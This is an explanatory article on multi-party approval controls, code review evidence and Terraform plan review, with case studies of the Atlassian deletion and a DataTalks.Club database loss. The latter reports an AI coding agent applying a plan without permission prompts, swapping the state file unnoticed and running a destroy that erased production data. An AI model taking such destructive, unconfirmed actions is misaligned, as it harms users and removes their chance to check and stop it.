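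DORA still gives the same advice. Version 1.2.2 of its core model, a later summary of its research, lists streamlined change approval among the capabilities that "predict" performance, though this too is a statistical relationship. Its 2023 report looked at reviews within teams and found that faster code review went with better delivery performance, but this again doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

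The DORA research program recommends that a colleague review each change during development, supported by automated tests, and says this meets the requirement for separation of duties. For an EU bank, that depends on whether a teammate can count as a separate function under Article 17.

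## How do cloud and code platforms enforce a second approval?

Multi-party authorization is a technical control that blocks a request until a set number of other people approve it. A company policy requiring a second approval for every deletion doesn't prevent an engineer from deleting a database if her account lets her do it alone. Cloud and code platforms offer several versions of the control, but some cover few of the operations that can destroy data, and some let a single administrator turn it off.

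### From request to execution

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers multi-party authorization for some operations on backups. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes the following sequence:

1. An employee asks for a protected operation. The system checks that her account has permission to perform it, and otherwise refuses at once.
2. The system records the request and holds it.
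3. The approvers receive an email with a link to a web portal, which shows them who made the request, what operation she wants, when and from which account she asked, and any comments she wrote.
4. Each approver approves or rejects the request. Not answering counts as a rejection.
5. Once enough approvers have agreed, the system checks her permissions again and performs the operation automatically. If the company has withdrawn her access in the meantime, nothing happens.
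6. The portal keeps the result. Approvers get no email about it, so they have to look it up.

A request passes when *m* of the *n* people on the approval team approve it. AWS requires at least two approvals from a team of three to twenty, so the smallest rule it allows is two of three. The third person provides cover if someone is absent. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, two approvers are both reachable 81% of the time, while at least two of three are reachable about 97% of the time.

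### What makes an approval binding

An approval should attach to one exact request. Snowflake, which hosts other companies' databases, enforces this strictly in a control made generally available in August 2026, according to Snowflake's *Aug 4, 2026* (2026). The system blocks a protected command and prompts the requester for a justification. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* explains that once the approvers agree, the requester must submit exactly the same command again, and the system compares it with the approved one before running it. The request then counts as executed.

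On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the approver grants a period of access rather than approving a single operation. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a Resource Guard, an object that belongs to a security administrator and controls the riskiest operations on a backup vault. When a backup administrator wants to delete backup data, the security administrator temporarily gives her a role on the guard that lets her do so. The role isn't limited to that deletion, so while it lasts she could presumably delete other backups too, if her permissions on the vault allow it.

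Approvals should also expire, because someone may connect a new program to the old database after a colleague has checked it. On AWS, a request expires 24 hours after the employee makes it, according to *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. Snowflake keeps requests open for three days by default, and the requester then has three more days to run an approved command. On Azure, the security administrator must take the role back or set an end date in advance, which Microsoft's *Azure Backup data protection best practices* recommends doing every time.

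An approval should lapse if the request changes. On GitHub, administrators can protect a branch, such as the main version of the code, so that a pull request needs approval before anyone merges it. If our engineer's colleague approves her edit and she then adds a second deletion to the same pull request, his approval still counts unless the administrators have turned on a setting that dismisses stale approvals. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, warns in its guide *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that an attacker could use this gap to add dangerous code just before the merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* also describes a setting that requires someone other than the person who made the latest changes to approve them, which helps when the approver edits the code himself.

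GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes a fix to how the platform enforces approvals. Before the fix, approvals on separate pull requests could combine, so code could sometimes enter a protected branch without an approved pull request.

The second approval must come from someone other than the requester, but GitHub did not always enforce this for deployments, in which a program installs merged code on live systems. A company can require a reviewer's consent before a deployment to a particular environment, such as production. According to GitHub's *Actions* (2023), a required reviewer could previously start and approve their own deployment. GitHub added an option to prevent this in October 2023, but administrators have to turn it on.

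Snowflake counts the requester's own approval by default if she is on the list of approvers. Since it also requires two approvals by default, she still needs a colleague's approval. But a company can lower the minimum to one, which would apparently let her approve her own request. Snowflake recommends requiring at least two approvals for every rule to prevent anyone from acting alone.

Finally, someone outside the requester's administrative control must manage the rule itself. Microsoft ranks three ways to do this. The weakest keeps the vault and the guard in one subscription, Azure's basic unit for managing resources. Separate subscriptions are better, and separate tenants, which are organisations with their own user accounts, are best. With separate tenants, an intruder who steals an administrator's password in the main tenant still can't perform the protected operations without consent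 from the other. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* similarly recommends that companies keep the approval team in a second organisation set up for recovery.

### What the controls cover

These controls protect only the operations they cover. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* names four for backups: gaining access to a vault to restore data, revoking that access, and attaching or detaching the approval team. Deleting a vault is not among them. The control is mainly for recovery. If an intruder takes over a company's main account, the approvers can let a separate recovery account reach the backups. A retention lock protects the vaults against deletion. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* lists it as a separate feature, and it doesn't depend on approvers.

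Azure's guard requires consent to delete backup data unless a company excludes that operation. Only two operations always need consent: removing the guard's protection and switching off "soft delete", which keeps deleted backups recoverable for a while. The guard protects only the backups, so it doesn't stop someone from deleting the live database.

Snowflake's list includes granting powerful roles, disabling multi-factor authentication and changing how long old data can be recovered. It does not include deleting a database. An intruder therefore couldn't shorten the recovery period alone, but our engineer could still delete the database without a colleague's approval if her role allowed it.

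Google uses a more general approach internally. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's handbook on secure and reliable systems, describes a shared software library that controls who may do what. Because Google's services use the same library, a team can require a second person for a particular action by editing a policy file. But the file becomes an obvious target, and the chapter says it may be among the most security-sensitive parts of a system's configuration.

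GitHub's controls cover merging code and deploying it. For deployments, administrators can list up to six users or teams as reviewers, but GitHub's *Deployments and environments* specifies that only one of them needs to approve. GitHub partly enforces this approval by withholding the environment's secrets, such as passwords, from the deployment program until a reviewer approves. For private code, required reviewers are available only on GitHub's Enterprise plan, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*.

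SLSA, a standard for protecting software against tampering, requires two-person review only at the highest of its four levels for source code. SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch. *Requirements Mapping*, which describes a tool for checking GitHub projects against the standard, requires only one approval, so the author presumably counts as one of the two. The tool also checks that stale approvals lapse and that someone approves the latest changes. It records the results when the branch changes, and anyone with access to the code can read them. An administrator could still turn the settings off temporarily, but code merged during that time should not qualify for the top level.

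| Control | Operations covered | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| AWS multi-party approval | Access to backup vaults for restoring data, the vault's link to its approval team, and some imports of payment keys | An administrator, with the approval team's consent |
| Microsoft's Resource Guard | Weakening a vault's protection and, unless excluded, deleting backup data | The guard's owner, or a vault administrator with the owner's consent |
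| Snowflake multi-party approval | Administrative roles, login rules, encryption keys, data retention and other security settings | An administrator, with the approvers' consent |
| Google's internal control | Whatever actions the policy files name | Whoever can change those files |
| GitHub protected branches | Merging code into chosen branches | The repository's administrators |
| GitHub deployment environments | Deployments to chosen environments | The administrators who configure them |
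| SLSA's two-party review | All changes to protected branches | The project's administrators, at the cost of its SLSA level |

### Deleting a backup vault

In this hypothetical example, our engineer's company applies a two-of-three rule to deleting backup vaults, an action that AWS's own control would not cover. A thief who has stolen the engineer's administrator account wants to destroy the backups before demanding a ransom. He asks to delete a vault called "archive-02" and adds the comment "Old customer database, no longer needed".

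If a thief uses an engineer's stolen account to request the deletion of a vault, the approval rule makes the system hold the request and email the three approvers instead of deleting the vault. The thief can't approve the request because the stolen account isn't on the approval team. If two approvers phone the engineer or don't answer the email, the request expires.

But the approvers have little to go on. They see a colleague's name, a familiar kind of operation, the name of a vault and a plausible reason. Nothing in the request tells them what else is in the vault. Suppose that each of them has a 30% chance of approving such a request without checking, and never approves it after a check. If they decide independently, the chance that at least two approve is

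3 × 0.30² × 0.70 + 0.30³ ≈ 0.22

So the thief succeeds about 22% of the time, compared with 30% if the company had one approver. Enlarging the team can reverse this improvement. If the team grows to ten people and two approvals are still enough, the thief's chance rises to about 85%, assuming the careful approvers ignore the request rather than reject it. Snowflake reduces this danger by ending a request after a single rejection, so one careful approver can stop the thief by rejecting the request in time.

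Barrett and colleagues recommend tying sensitive actions to a ticket or case that a program can check, instead of a comment that anyone can make up. The company's system could refuse to delete a vault unless an open ticket names it. It could also show approvers when someone last restored data from the vault and which systems still send backups there.

A platform can prove that two accounts approved a change, but its log looks the same whether or not two people checked the change carefully.

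If the stolen account can also edit the list of approvers, the thief no longer has to persuade anyone to approve the deletion. He creates two accounts, puts them on the approval team in place of two real approvers, requests the deletion and approves it from both accounts. The platform still enforces the rule, but this delays him by only a few minutes. The Stryker attackers may have had a similar opportunity.

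Platforms usually defend against this by requiring approval for changes to the approval rule itself. In AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval*, an administrator must get the current team's approval before changing the approvers, lowering the number of approvals or deleting the team. Snowflake requires every policy to contain such a rule. At our engineer's company, the thief would then need two real approvers to agree to replace their own team, which should look much stranger to them than a request to delete an old vault.

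An administrator who runs the company's login system could impersonate an approver by resetting her password, logging in as her and voting. AWS (2026) addressed this in February by emailing a six-digit code to the approver when she votes. She has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. In May, AWS (2026) announced the same requirement for votes on backup vaults. The code stops an administrator who controls only the logins, but presumably not one who can also read the approvers' email.

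Snowflake instead protects the approvers' accounts. It requires multi-party approval to reset an approver's password or change their email address through a database command, and to change the single sign-on settings that determine who can log in as an approver. Any setting that affects who counts as an approver needs the same protection as the approver list, or must be under a different administrator's control, as in AWS's separate recovery organisation.

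None of these measures detects one person who legitimately holds two accounts. An administrator might have an ordinary account and a privileged one, or keep the login of a contractor who has left. Snowflake bars service users (accounts that programs use) from approving, and requires approvers to use multi-factor authentication. This makes it harder to use somebody else's account, but one person can still pass the check on two accounts, for example with two phones. Companies have to compare the approver list with their staff records, and Snowflake suggests reviewing the list every quarter.

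### When nobody can approve

Requiring a second approval can block an urgent repair as well as a theft. AWS advises against using its approval control for operations that can't wait. It also stores all approval teams in its northern Virginia region, which other regions depend on, so an outage there could presumably delay approvals elsewhere.

Approvers are probably unavailable more often than cloud regions are. AWS classes an approver as inactive if they have failed to respond in at least two sessions or can no longer log in. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to send the approval team a test request to see who responds, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026). The test is useful for checking whether approvers can be reached, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read a request.

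Many organisations provide a way to bypass the control in an emergency, often called "breakglass" after the glass over a fire alarm. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it to the engineers responsible for keeping services running, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. The breakglass mechanism for Google's network controls works only from certain rooms with extra physical security. Teammates at Google usually review emergency access afterwards, because they know the work well enough to notice when a colleague keeps opening something she doesn't need. Snowflake's customers must file a support ticket so that the company's staff can intervene. An attacker could exploit either route, so each needs protection as strong as the rule it bypasses.

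Changes made in an emergency can still involve a second person. Monzo (2023), a British bank, normally requires code review for infrastructure changes, but during an incident it wants two engineers to be able to raise their privileges together for a short time, which avoids the delay of a pull request. The approval is broad because neither engineer knows in advance exactly which commands they will need, but the second can watch the work as it happens, much as a nuclear team does.

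Barrett and colleagues consider an approval system of little value if the approver can't realistically say no. An approver may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

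## How often does code review catch a bad change?

The main field studies of code review don't show what share of bad changes it catches, because review logs record only the errors reviewers found. The studies do show that reviewers report bugs less often than programmers expect, and that many approvals come without comment. The largest studies use data from roughly 2012 to 2016, before AI agents wrote code, so they provide a baseline for human review of human-written code.

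### Planting errors

In the formula for the share of errors that pass, *b* is the share that an approver misses when he actually looks. To measure *b*, researchers need to know where the errors are, and one way to know is to plant them. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants reviewed a change to five files without knowing that two of the files each contained a planted bug, unrelated to the other. Participants were randomly assigned to see one faulty file first and the other last, or to see them with those two swapped. The researchers recorded which bugs each person found and how long each file was on screen. Records like these can distinguish a bug that a reviewer never scrolled to from one that he had on screen but missed.

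But a catch rate from such an experiment applies only to bugs like the planted ones. A wrong sign in a formula is visible in the code itself, but a participant who has never seen the company's systems would have almost no chance of noticing if the engineer's deletion broke a billing program that her edit doesn't mention.

Evidence about reading speed is also limited. The 200 lines an hour that researchers often treat as the maximum speed for proper code review comes from a study of student projects. Companies that sell review tools have an interest in publishing high catch rates, so their figures deserve extra caution.

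### What reviewers write about

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. The researchers watched 17 employees review changes, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

Among the programmers, 44% reviewed code mainly to find defects and 39% mainly to improve it, for example by making it more readable. However, about 29% of comments suggested improvements, while only 14% concerned defects. Most of the defects were simple logic errors, such as a forgotten special case. Only six of the 570 comments pointed out a high-level defect, and five pointed out a security problem. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites older studies with a similar pattern, in which about 75% of comments concerned maintainability (how easy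 the code is to read and change).

The 14% is the share of review comments that concern defects, not the share of bad changes that reviewers catch. A reviewer can write nine comments about variable names and one that stops a serious failure. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which excludes every change approved without comment.

Bacchelli and Bird explain that reviews find few defects because reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other aim of review. Some 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. They concluded that relying on review for quality assurance "may be fraught".

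*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 9 million changes at Google that more than 25,000 people wrote or reviewed between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, and the review took less than four hours. Earlier researchers had found median times to approval of about 15 to 20 hours at AMD, Chrome OS and three Microsoft projects. Over 80% of the changes at Google needed at most one round of corrections, and most received no comment apart from the approval.

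The researchers also surveyed 98 engineers who had recently submitted a change, and 44 replied. All 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but only two said the comments on their change had found a bug. That is about 5%, though with so few replies the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 15%.

Calculating the catch rate requires knowing how many bad changes reviewers miss, as well as how many they find. For example, if reviewers find bugs in 5% of all changes, they catch every bad change if only 5% of changes contain bugs, but just a tenth of the bad changes if half do.

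Most of these researchers worked at Google, which built the review tool. They report that 97% of Google's developers were satisfied with it, but that figure comes from the company's internal surveys and doesn't measure how many errors reviewers caught.

### Does reviewed code have fewer bugs later?

Another approach is to wait for the missed errors to appear. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) did this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* for four releases of three open-source projects (Qt, for building applications; VTK, for graphics; and ITK, for medical and other images). They had hoped to include Android and LibreOffice, but could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review.

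The researchers divided each release into components, which are folders of code. For each component, they calculated the share of recent changes that had been reviewed and counted the bugs that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression to test whether the two were related, controlling for other predictors of bugs, such as the component's size, its earlier bugs and its number of occasional contributors.

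Components with more review had significantly fewer later bugs in two of the four releases, Qt 5.0 and VTK. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted at least one later bug in a typical component if fewer than 60% of its changes had been through review. The raw counts, which don't allow for size or anything else, are less consistent:

| Release | Fully reviewed components that had later bugs | Other components that had later bugs |
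|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Fully reviewed components were less likely to have bugs in both versions of Qt, but more likely to have them in the other two projects. A test for fewer bugs in fully reviewed components gave a significant result only for Qt 5.1. In Qt 5.0, 222 of the 254 components with later bugs had been fully reviewed, so many bugs clearly got through review.

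McIntosh and colleagues suspected that some of these reviews were too weak to help. Among fully reviewed components, they measured three signs of weakness: changes that only the author had approved, changes approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and changes that nobody had discussed. They left out VTK because it had too few fully reviewed components. Components with more undiscussed changes had significantly more later bugs in all three remaining releases. Hasty approval was significantly linked to later bugs only in Qt 5.1, and self-approval only in Qt 5.0.

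The self-approval result is the most relevant to the two-person rule because these changes had no second approver. The model predicted five additional bugs in a component if authors alone had approved at least 84% of its changes. This is the largest effect in the study, but it appeared in one of three releases. The researchers also rounded predictions up to whole bugs, so a prediction of 0.1 counted as one.

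McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues extended their earlier study in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), adding reviewers' expertise, and again found a significant link between review and quality. But the result did not replicate well. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google Chrome. Its model explained about 62% of the variation in bugs among components of Qt 5.0, and still explained 61% after the researchers removed every measure of review. Discussion length was a useful predictor in Qt but not in Chrome, and results also depended on which other variables the researchers kept in the model.

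Krutauz and colleagues then used Bayesian networks, which map how the variables relate to one another instead of treating each as a separate cause of bugs. They found no direct link between review and later bugs. For example, undiscussed changes tended to occur in files that already had a history of bugs, and such files go on to have more. Lack of discussion may therefore be a sign of neglected code rather than a cause of later bugs. When they discussed their results with McIntosh, he said he didn't expect review measures to explain more than traditional ones like size.

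I think the replication seriously weakens the claim that more discussion prevents bugs, but it provides much less evidence about whether having a reviewer prevents them. Chrome required review of every change, and about 90% of the components in Qt 5.0 were fully reviewed, so there was little unreviewed code for comparison. Teams may also review their most dangerous code most carefully, which would hide some of the benefit of review.

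### Can anyone count rubber stamps?

Rubber-stamping means approving a change without a check that could find an error. Logs don't record whether such a check took place, so researchers count possible signs of rubber-stamping, such as approvals without comments, very fast approvals and approvals of very large changes.

Estimates of how often reviews are superficial depend heavily on how "superficial" is defined. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites studies that found no comments on 64.7% of pull requests and a "looks good to me" on 18%, while another study classed 14% of reviews as shallow. At the earlier miss rates of 30% each for author and approver, 9% of errors would pass if every approval followed a real check. About 23% would pass if all the approvals without comments were given without a check and the rest followed a real one.

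There is some evidence that people read changes they approve without comment. Reviewers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that they talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases, and those conversations leave no written comments. At Google, the median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, which suggests about 40 minutes per change. This estimate is rough because it divides one median by another, and Google's measure counted pauses of up to ten minutes as reviewing. Most of the time may also have gone to the minority of changes that attracted comments. Still, it would be surprising if developers spent that long reviewing and never read the other changes.

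Written comments don't prove that a reviewer checked a change properly. One senior developer at Microsoft recalled reviewers who commented on formatting and missed security problems. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), an observational study of experienced reviewers, reports that sessions lasted 19 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 18 minutes. The reviewers often approved a change while asking for corrections, because they trusted the author to make them without another review. In those cases, the approver has read the original change carefully but hasn't reviewed the corrected version that goes live.

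Speed is more informative, at least when an approval is fast. A reviewer who approves a 400-line change half an hour after the author uploads it must have read at 800 lines an hour or faster, unless he had already seen it. McIntosh and colleagues therefore argue that any review their measure flags as rushed really was rushed. But a slow approval doesn't show a careful reading. Reviewers don't record when they start to read, so the measure misses a reviewer who ignores a request all day and then approves it in ten seconds.

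A limit on lines read per hour is also little help in judging reviews of short changes. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would finish Google's median change in about seven minutes, so an approval within ten minutes is no cause for suspicion. If the deletion of the old database is a one-line edit, a reviewer could read it in 18 seconds at that rate, but could not check in that time which programs still use the database.

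At 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change should take ten hours to review, so a same-day approval can look like a rubber stamp. Anyone counting rubber stamps this way has to first exclude changes that contain automatically generated code or big deletions, which few people would read line by line. Many of the larger changes at Google were of this kind, and the average number of comments per change there rose with size only up to about 1,250 lines, where it reached 12.5.

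Researchers can't easily solve the problem by reading the comments either. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) tried to separate comments about the substance of a change from short ones such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) or "done" in recent GitHub pull requests. The boundary was so unstable that they merged the two categories.

Their data also show why it is getting harder to measure how people review each other's work. Of 5,574 pull requests by human authors, 34.5% had no review, and AI tools alone reviewed more than half of the rest. Only about 31% had any human reviewer. These projects also received pull requests from AI agents, so they aren't typical of all software and can't be treated as a baseline from before agents were in use.

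Review comments may become less frequent because reviewers know the code better or because they inspect it less carefully, and you can't tell which from the number of comments. At Google, authors received fewer comments the longer they had worked there, and Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers had fewer questions as they came to know the code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which concerns code written by AI agents, found that reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience and interpreted this as consistent with less careful inspection.

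### Is review worth it for other reasons?

A defender of code review could accept all of this and argue that review has other benefits. Colleagues learn about each other's code, and authors take more care, or abandon a bad idea, because they know someone will review the change.

There is fairly good evidence that review spreads knowledge of the code. Developers at Google had reviewed many files they had not edited, so review exposed them to code they would not otherwise have seen. This measures exposure rather than learning, and the researchers wanted to know more about how reviewing a file affects a developer's fluency. At Microsoft, all but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned learning as a reason for review, although only 8% of the programmers surveyed ranked it first.

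Developers may be learning less from code review than they used to. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company where AI tools are widespread (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). Half agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new ways of coding, and 28% disagreed.

There is less evidence that review deters bad changes. Managers at Microsoft said that nobody should be able to make changes secretly, and one thought that having to explain code to colleagues improved it more than the outcome of the review did. If she is right, review reduces *a*, the share of errors that authors miss, before the approver does anything. This is plausible, but it is only an opinion, and review logs don't record the errors that authors fixed before asking for review or the sabotage they decided against.

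An approver who rubber-stamps a change without reading it learns nothing from it, and authors will probably stop worrying about reviewers once they notice that nobody reads their changes. Sharing knowledge also doesn't require approval in advance, since a colleague could learn just as much by reading the change a day later. Reviewing it afterward would be fine if the change is easy to reverse, but would be too late to prevent the deletion of a database.

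## What should a reviewer check in an infrastructure plan?

A reviewer should mainly check what an infrastructure change will delete or replace, and whether the author intended that. The text of the change often doesn't show these effects. A one-line edit may relabel a server or destroy a database, depending on what the cloud provider allows. Tools such as Terraform can list the effects before the change is applied.

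### From text files to a plan

With infrastructure as code, engineers describe servers, networks and databases in text files instead of setting them up by hand. Terraform also keeps a state file, which records the real objects it manages. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains how the tool makes a plan. It reads the real objects to bring the state up to date, compares the text files with the state, and proposes actions that would make the real objects match the text. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* lists four main kinds:

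| Mark in the plan | Action | When Terraform proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| `+` | Create | The files describe an object that is not in the state |
| `~` | Update in place | A setting has changed and Terraform can edit it |
| `-` | Destroy | The state contains an object that the files no longer describe |
| `-/+` | Destroy and re-create | A setting has changed and the provider doesn't allow anyone to edit it |

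The deletion of the old customer database would go like this:

1. **Write.** The engineer removes the database's entry from the text files and opens a pull request.
2. **Plan.** She runs the plan command and saves the result to a file.
3. **Review.** Her colleague reads a printed version of the saved plan. It should name the old database and end with "0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy".
4. **Approve.** He consents to that plan.
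5. **Apply.** Terraform carries out the saved plan.

The company has to apply the same plan file that the reviewer approved. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, if someone runs the command without a saved plan, Terraform makes a new one and asks for confirmation. If another engineer has merged a change since the review, the new plan will include that change, which the reviewer hasn't seen. The `-auto-approve` option skips the confirmation, even for deletions.

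When applying a saved plan, Terraform performs only the actions listed in it. It doesn't ask for confirmation, because supplying the file counts as approval. The company therefore needs another control, such as a required-reviewer rule on its code platform, to block the command until a colleague approves the plan.

Many teams attach a preliminary plan to the pull request and make a new one after merging. HashiCorp warns that other changes made between the two plans can alter the effect, and advises checking the final plan too. For a risky change, reviewers should give binding approval after the final plan exists.

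Terraform rejects some out-of-date plans. A forum answer, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that every version of the state has an identifier for the series it belongs to and a serial number that goes up with each new version. A saved plan records both. If an engineer saves a plan at serial number 41 and a colleague's change then moves the state to 42, Terraform rejects the saved plan.

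This check covers only the state file. If someone connects a new billing program to the old database after the review, the state file stays the same and Terraform accepts the plan. The check can also reject a plan when nothing important has changed. According to *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, Terraform has no direct way to compare two plans, but an approver can print both and compare the text. The approver could then concentrate on the differences instead of rereading everything or assuming the new plan is the same.

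### One line in 200

Suppose the engineer adds a cost-centre label to all 200 of the company's resources, so that the finance team can see who is spending what. In the same pull request, she turns on encryption for the current customer database. This is a sensible security measure, but the provider allows it only when someone creates a database. The plan, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
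  # server.web_001 will be updated in place
  ~ labels    = { + cost_centre = "4410" }

  ... 130 more resources with the same change ...

  # database.customers must be replaced
-/+ encrypted = false -> true    # forces replacement
  ~ labels    = { + cost_centre = "4410" }
  ~ address   = "db-7.internal" -> (known after apply)

  ... 68 more resources with the same change ...

Plan: 1 to add, 199 to change, 1 to destroy.
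```

If each resource takes up six lines, the full plan has about 1,200. At 200 lines an hour, the usual upper limit for careful code review, it would take six hours to read. A colleague who skims it sees a pull request called "Add cost-centre labels" and screen after screen of the same harmless edit. The last line shows that Terraform will destroy something, but not what. He may assume it is a server, which companies replace all the time.

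A short program can find the dangerous line. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows how to convert a saved plan into JSON, a format that other programs can read. Each resource then has a list of actions. A deletion is marked "delete" and a replacement "delete" and "create", so the program only has to pick out entries that contain "delete":

```
REPLACE  database.customers   encrypted: false -> true
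         reason: cannot update in place
```

The reviewer can now ask what will happen to the customers' data. By default, Terraform destroys the old database before creating the new one, which starts out empty unless someone has arranged to restore the data. Terraform can create the new database first, but that doesn't copy the data either. The engineer should create an encrypted database alongside the old one, move the data, and delete the old one in a later change.

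Filtering on the actions is safer than filtering on the reasons. According to the documentation for OpenTofu, an open-source offshoot of Terraform, its reason codes are only display hints and may change.

### What a plan can leave out

A Terraform plan can't show values that the provider assigns later, so the new database's address appears as "(known after apply)". This is usually harmless, but a program outside Terraform that has the old address in its settings will lose its connection, and the plan won't show that. Terraform also hides values that an engineer has marked as sensitive. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the value whose change forces a replacement is hidden, so a reviewer can see that it has changed but not how.

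Drift occurs when someone changes the live system outside Terraform, so that it no longer matches the text files. For example, an engineer might enlarge a server by hand during an outage. The next plan will include shrinking it again, even if the pull request is about something else, so a reviewer should ask about any line in the plan that the pull request doesn't explain. Reviewers can't rely on Terraform to report every outside change, because since version 1.2, according to IBM, which owns HashiCorp, plans have included only those directly relevant to something Terraform proposes to modify.

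A missing or wrong state file is more dangerous. If the state is empty, Terraform plans to create everything again, because it has no record that anything exists. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes two versions of Terraform that could empty the state file and report success, instead of showing an error, after an engineer made an incorrect change to the text files. According to a HashiCorp support page, Terraform may also plan to create an existing resource again if the account it uses can create such resources but not read them.

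In these cases the plan contains only creations, so a list filtered to show deletions will be empty. The reviewer has to notice that there are too many creations.

### Atlassian deletes 883 sites

In April 2022, the Australian software company Atlassian deleted the sites of 775 customers with a peer-reviewed script. The script didn't use Terraform, but its reviewer faced the same problem as the reviewer of a Terraform plan. Atlassian (2022) describes the incident in detail.

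Atlassian wanted to remove an old app from customers' sites, where they kept their projects and documents. The team that requested the deletion gave the team running it a list of identifiers, but these were for the customers' entire sites instead of the app. The deletion system accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted the matching app or site without a warning.

The peer reviewers focused on which function the script called and how. The code worked as intended, but the reviewers did not check whether the identifiers that determined what it would delete referred to apps or sites.

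Two other checks were falsely reassuring. Atlassian tested the script in a practice environment, but the identifiers didn't exist there, so the test could not reveal the error. It then ran the script on 30 real sites. This worked because staff had collected those identifiers before the misunderstanding, so the trial was good evidence that the code worked but didn't test the second list.

Every identifier on that list was wrong, so a reviewer who looked up just one would probably have found the mistake. The reviewer would have needed to check Atlassian's own records, because the requesting team, if asked, might have repeated the same error.

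Atlassian's script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. The first customer complained after eight minutes, when roughly 300 sites had been deleted if the pace was steady. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard procedure. Staff took more than an hour to connect the complaint to the script. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back, though almost no data was lost.

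Atlassian's chief technology officer had earlier named a second error. According to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, the script could mark sites for deletion, which made recovery possible, or delete them permanently. Staff ran it in the permanent mode. The later review doesn't list this error among its two main problems, but its first remedy addresses it. Atlassian blocked bulk deletions of sites and promised that deleted data would remain recoverable for a time. It also promised to try deletions on its own sites before extending them to customers in stages. Atlassian (2022) reported in a November update that it had also reduced the number of services able to delete data.

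### DataTalks.Club loses its database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, an AI coding agent made by Anthropic, to set up a second website. He added it to the Terraform files for his course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised keeping the two apart. He described what followed in two accounts: Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

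1. Grigorev had a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform planned to create everything again. He expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. The agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission, and had started applying the plan before he could work out why. He stopped it partway.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and, as he recalled in the interview, to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified them and was deleting them.
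3. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything in the state, because this would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev agreed with the reasoning and let it run.
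5. The course website stopped loading. He looked for the database in his Amazon account and found that it had gone, along with the servers and the network.

Grigorev saw the command and a plausible reason for it, but neither account mentions him seeing a list of what it would delete. The command normally prints this list and waits for someone to type "yes", though in his timeline he describes the command as auto-approved. The list would have included the course database, which he would surely have recognised.

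The database was lost because the state file changed after Grigorev decided to clean up but before the cleanup command ran, and nobody made a new plan and read it. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates, which were a nuisance.

Grigorev expected to restore a nightly backup, but Amazon had deleted the backups along with the database. Its support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. He now keeps independent backups and tests every day that he can restore one. He also stores the state file online, reads every plan himself and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

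### What machines check better

A program can check the two-hundredth line of a plan as reliably as the first, so companies can use one for checks that depend on counting or on recognising a type of resource.

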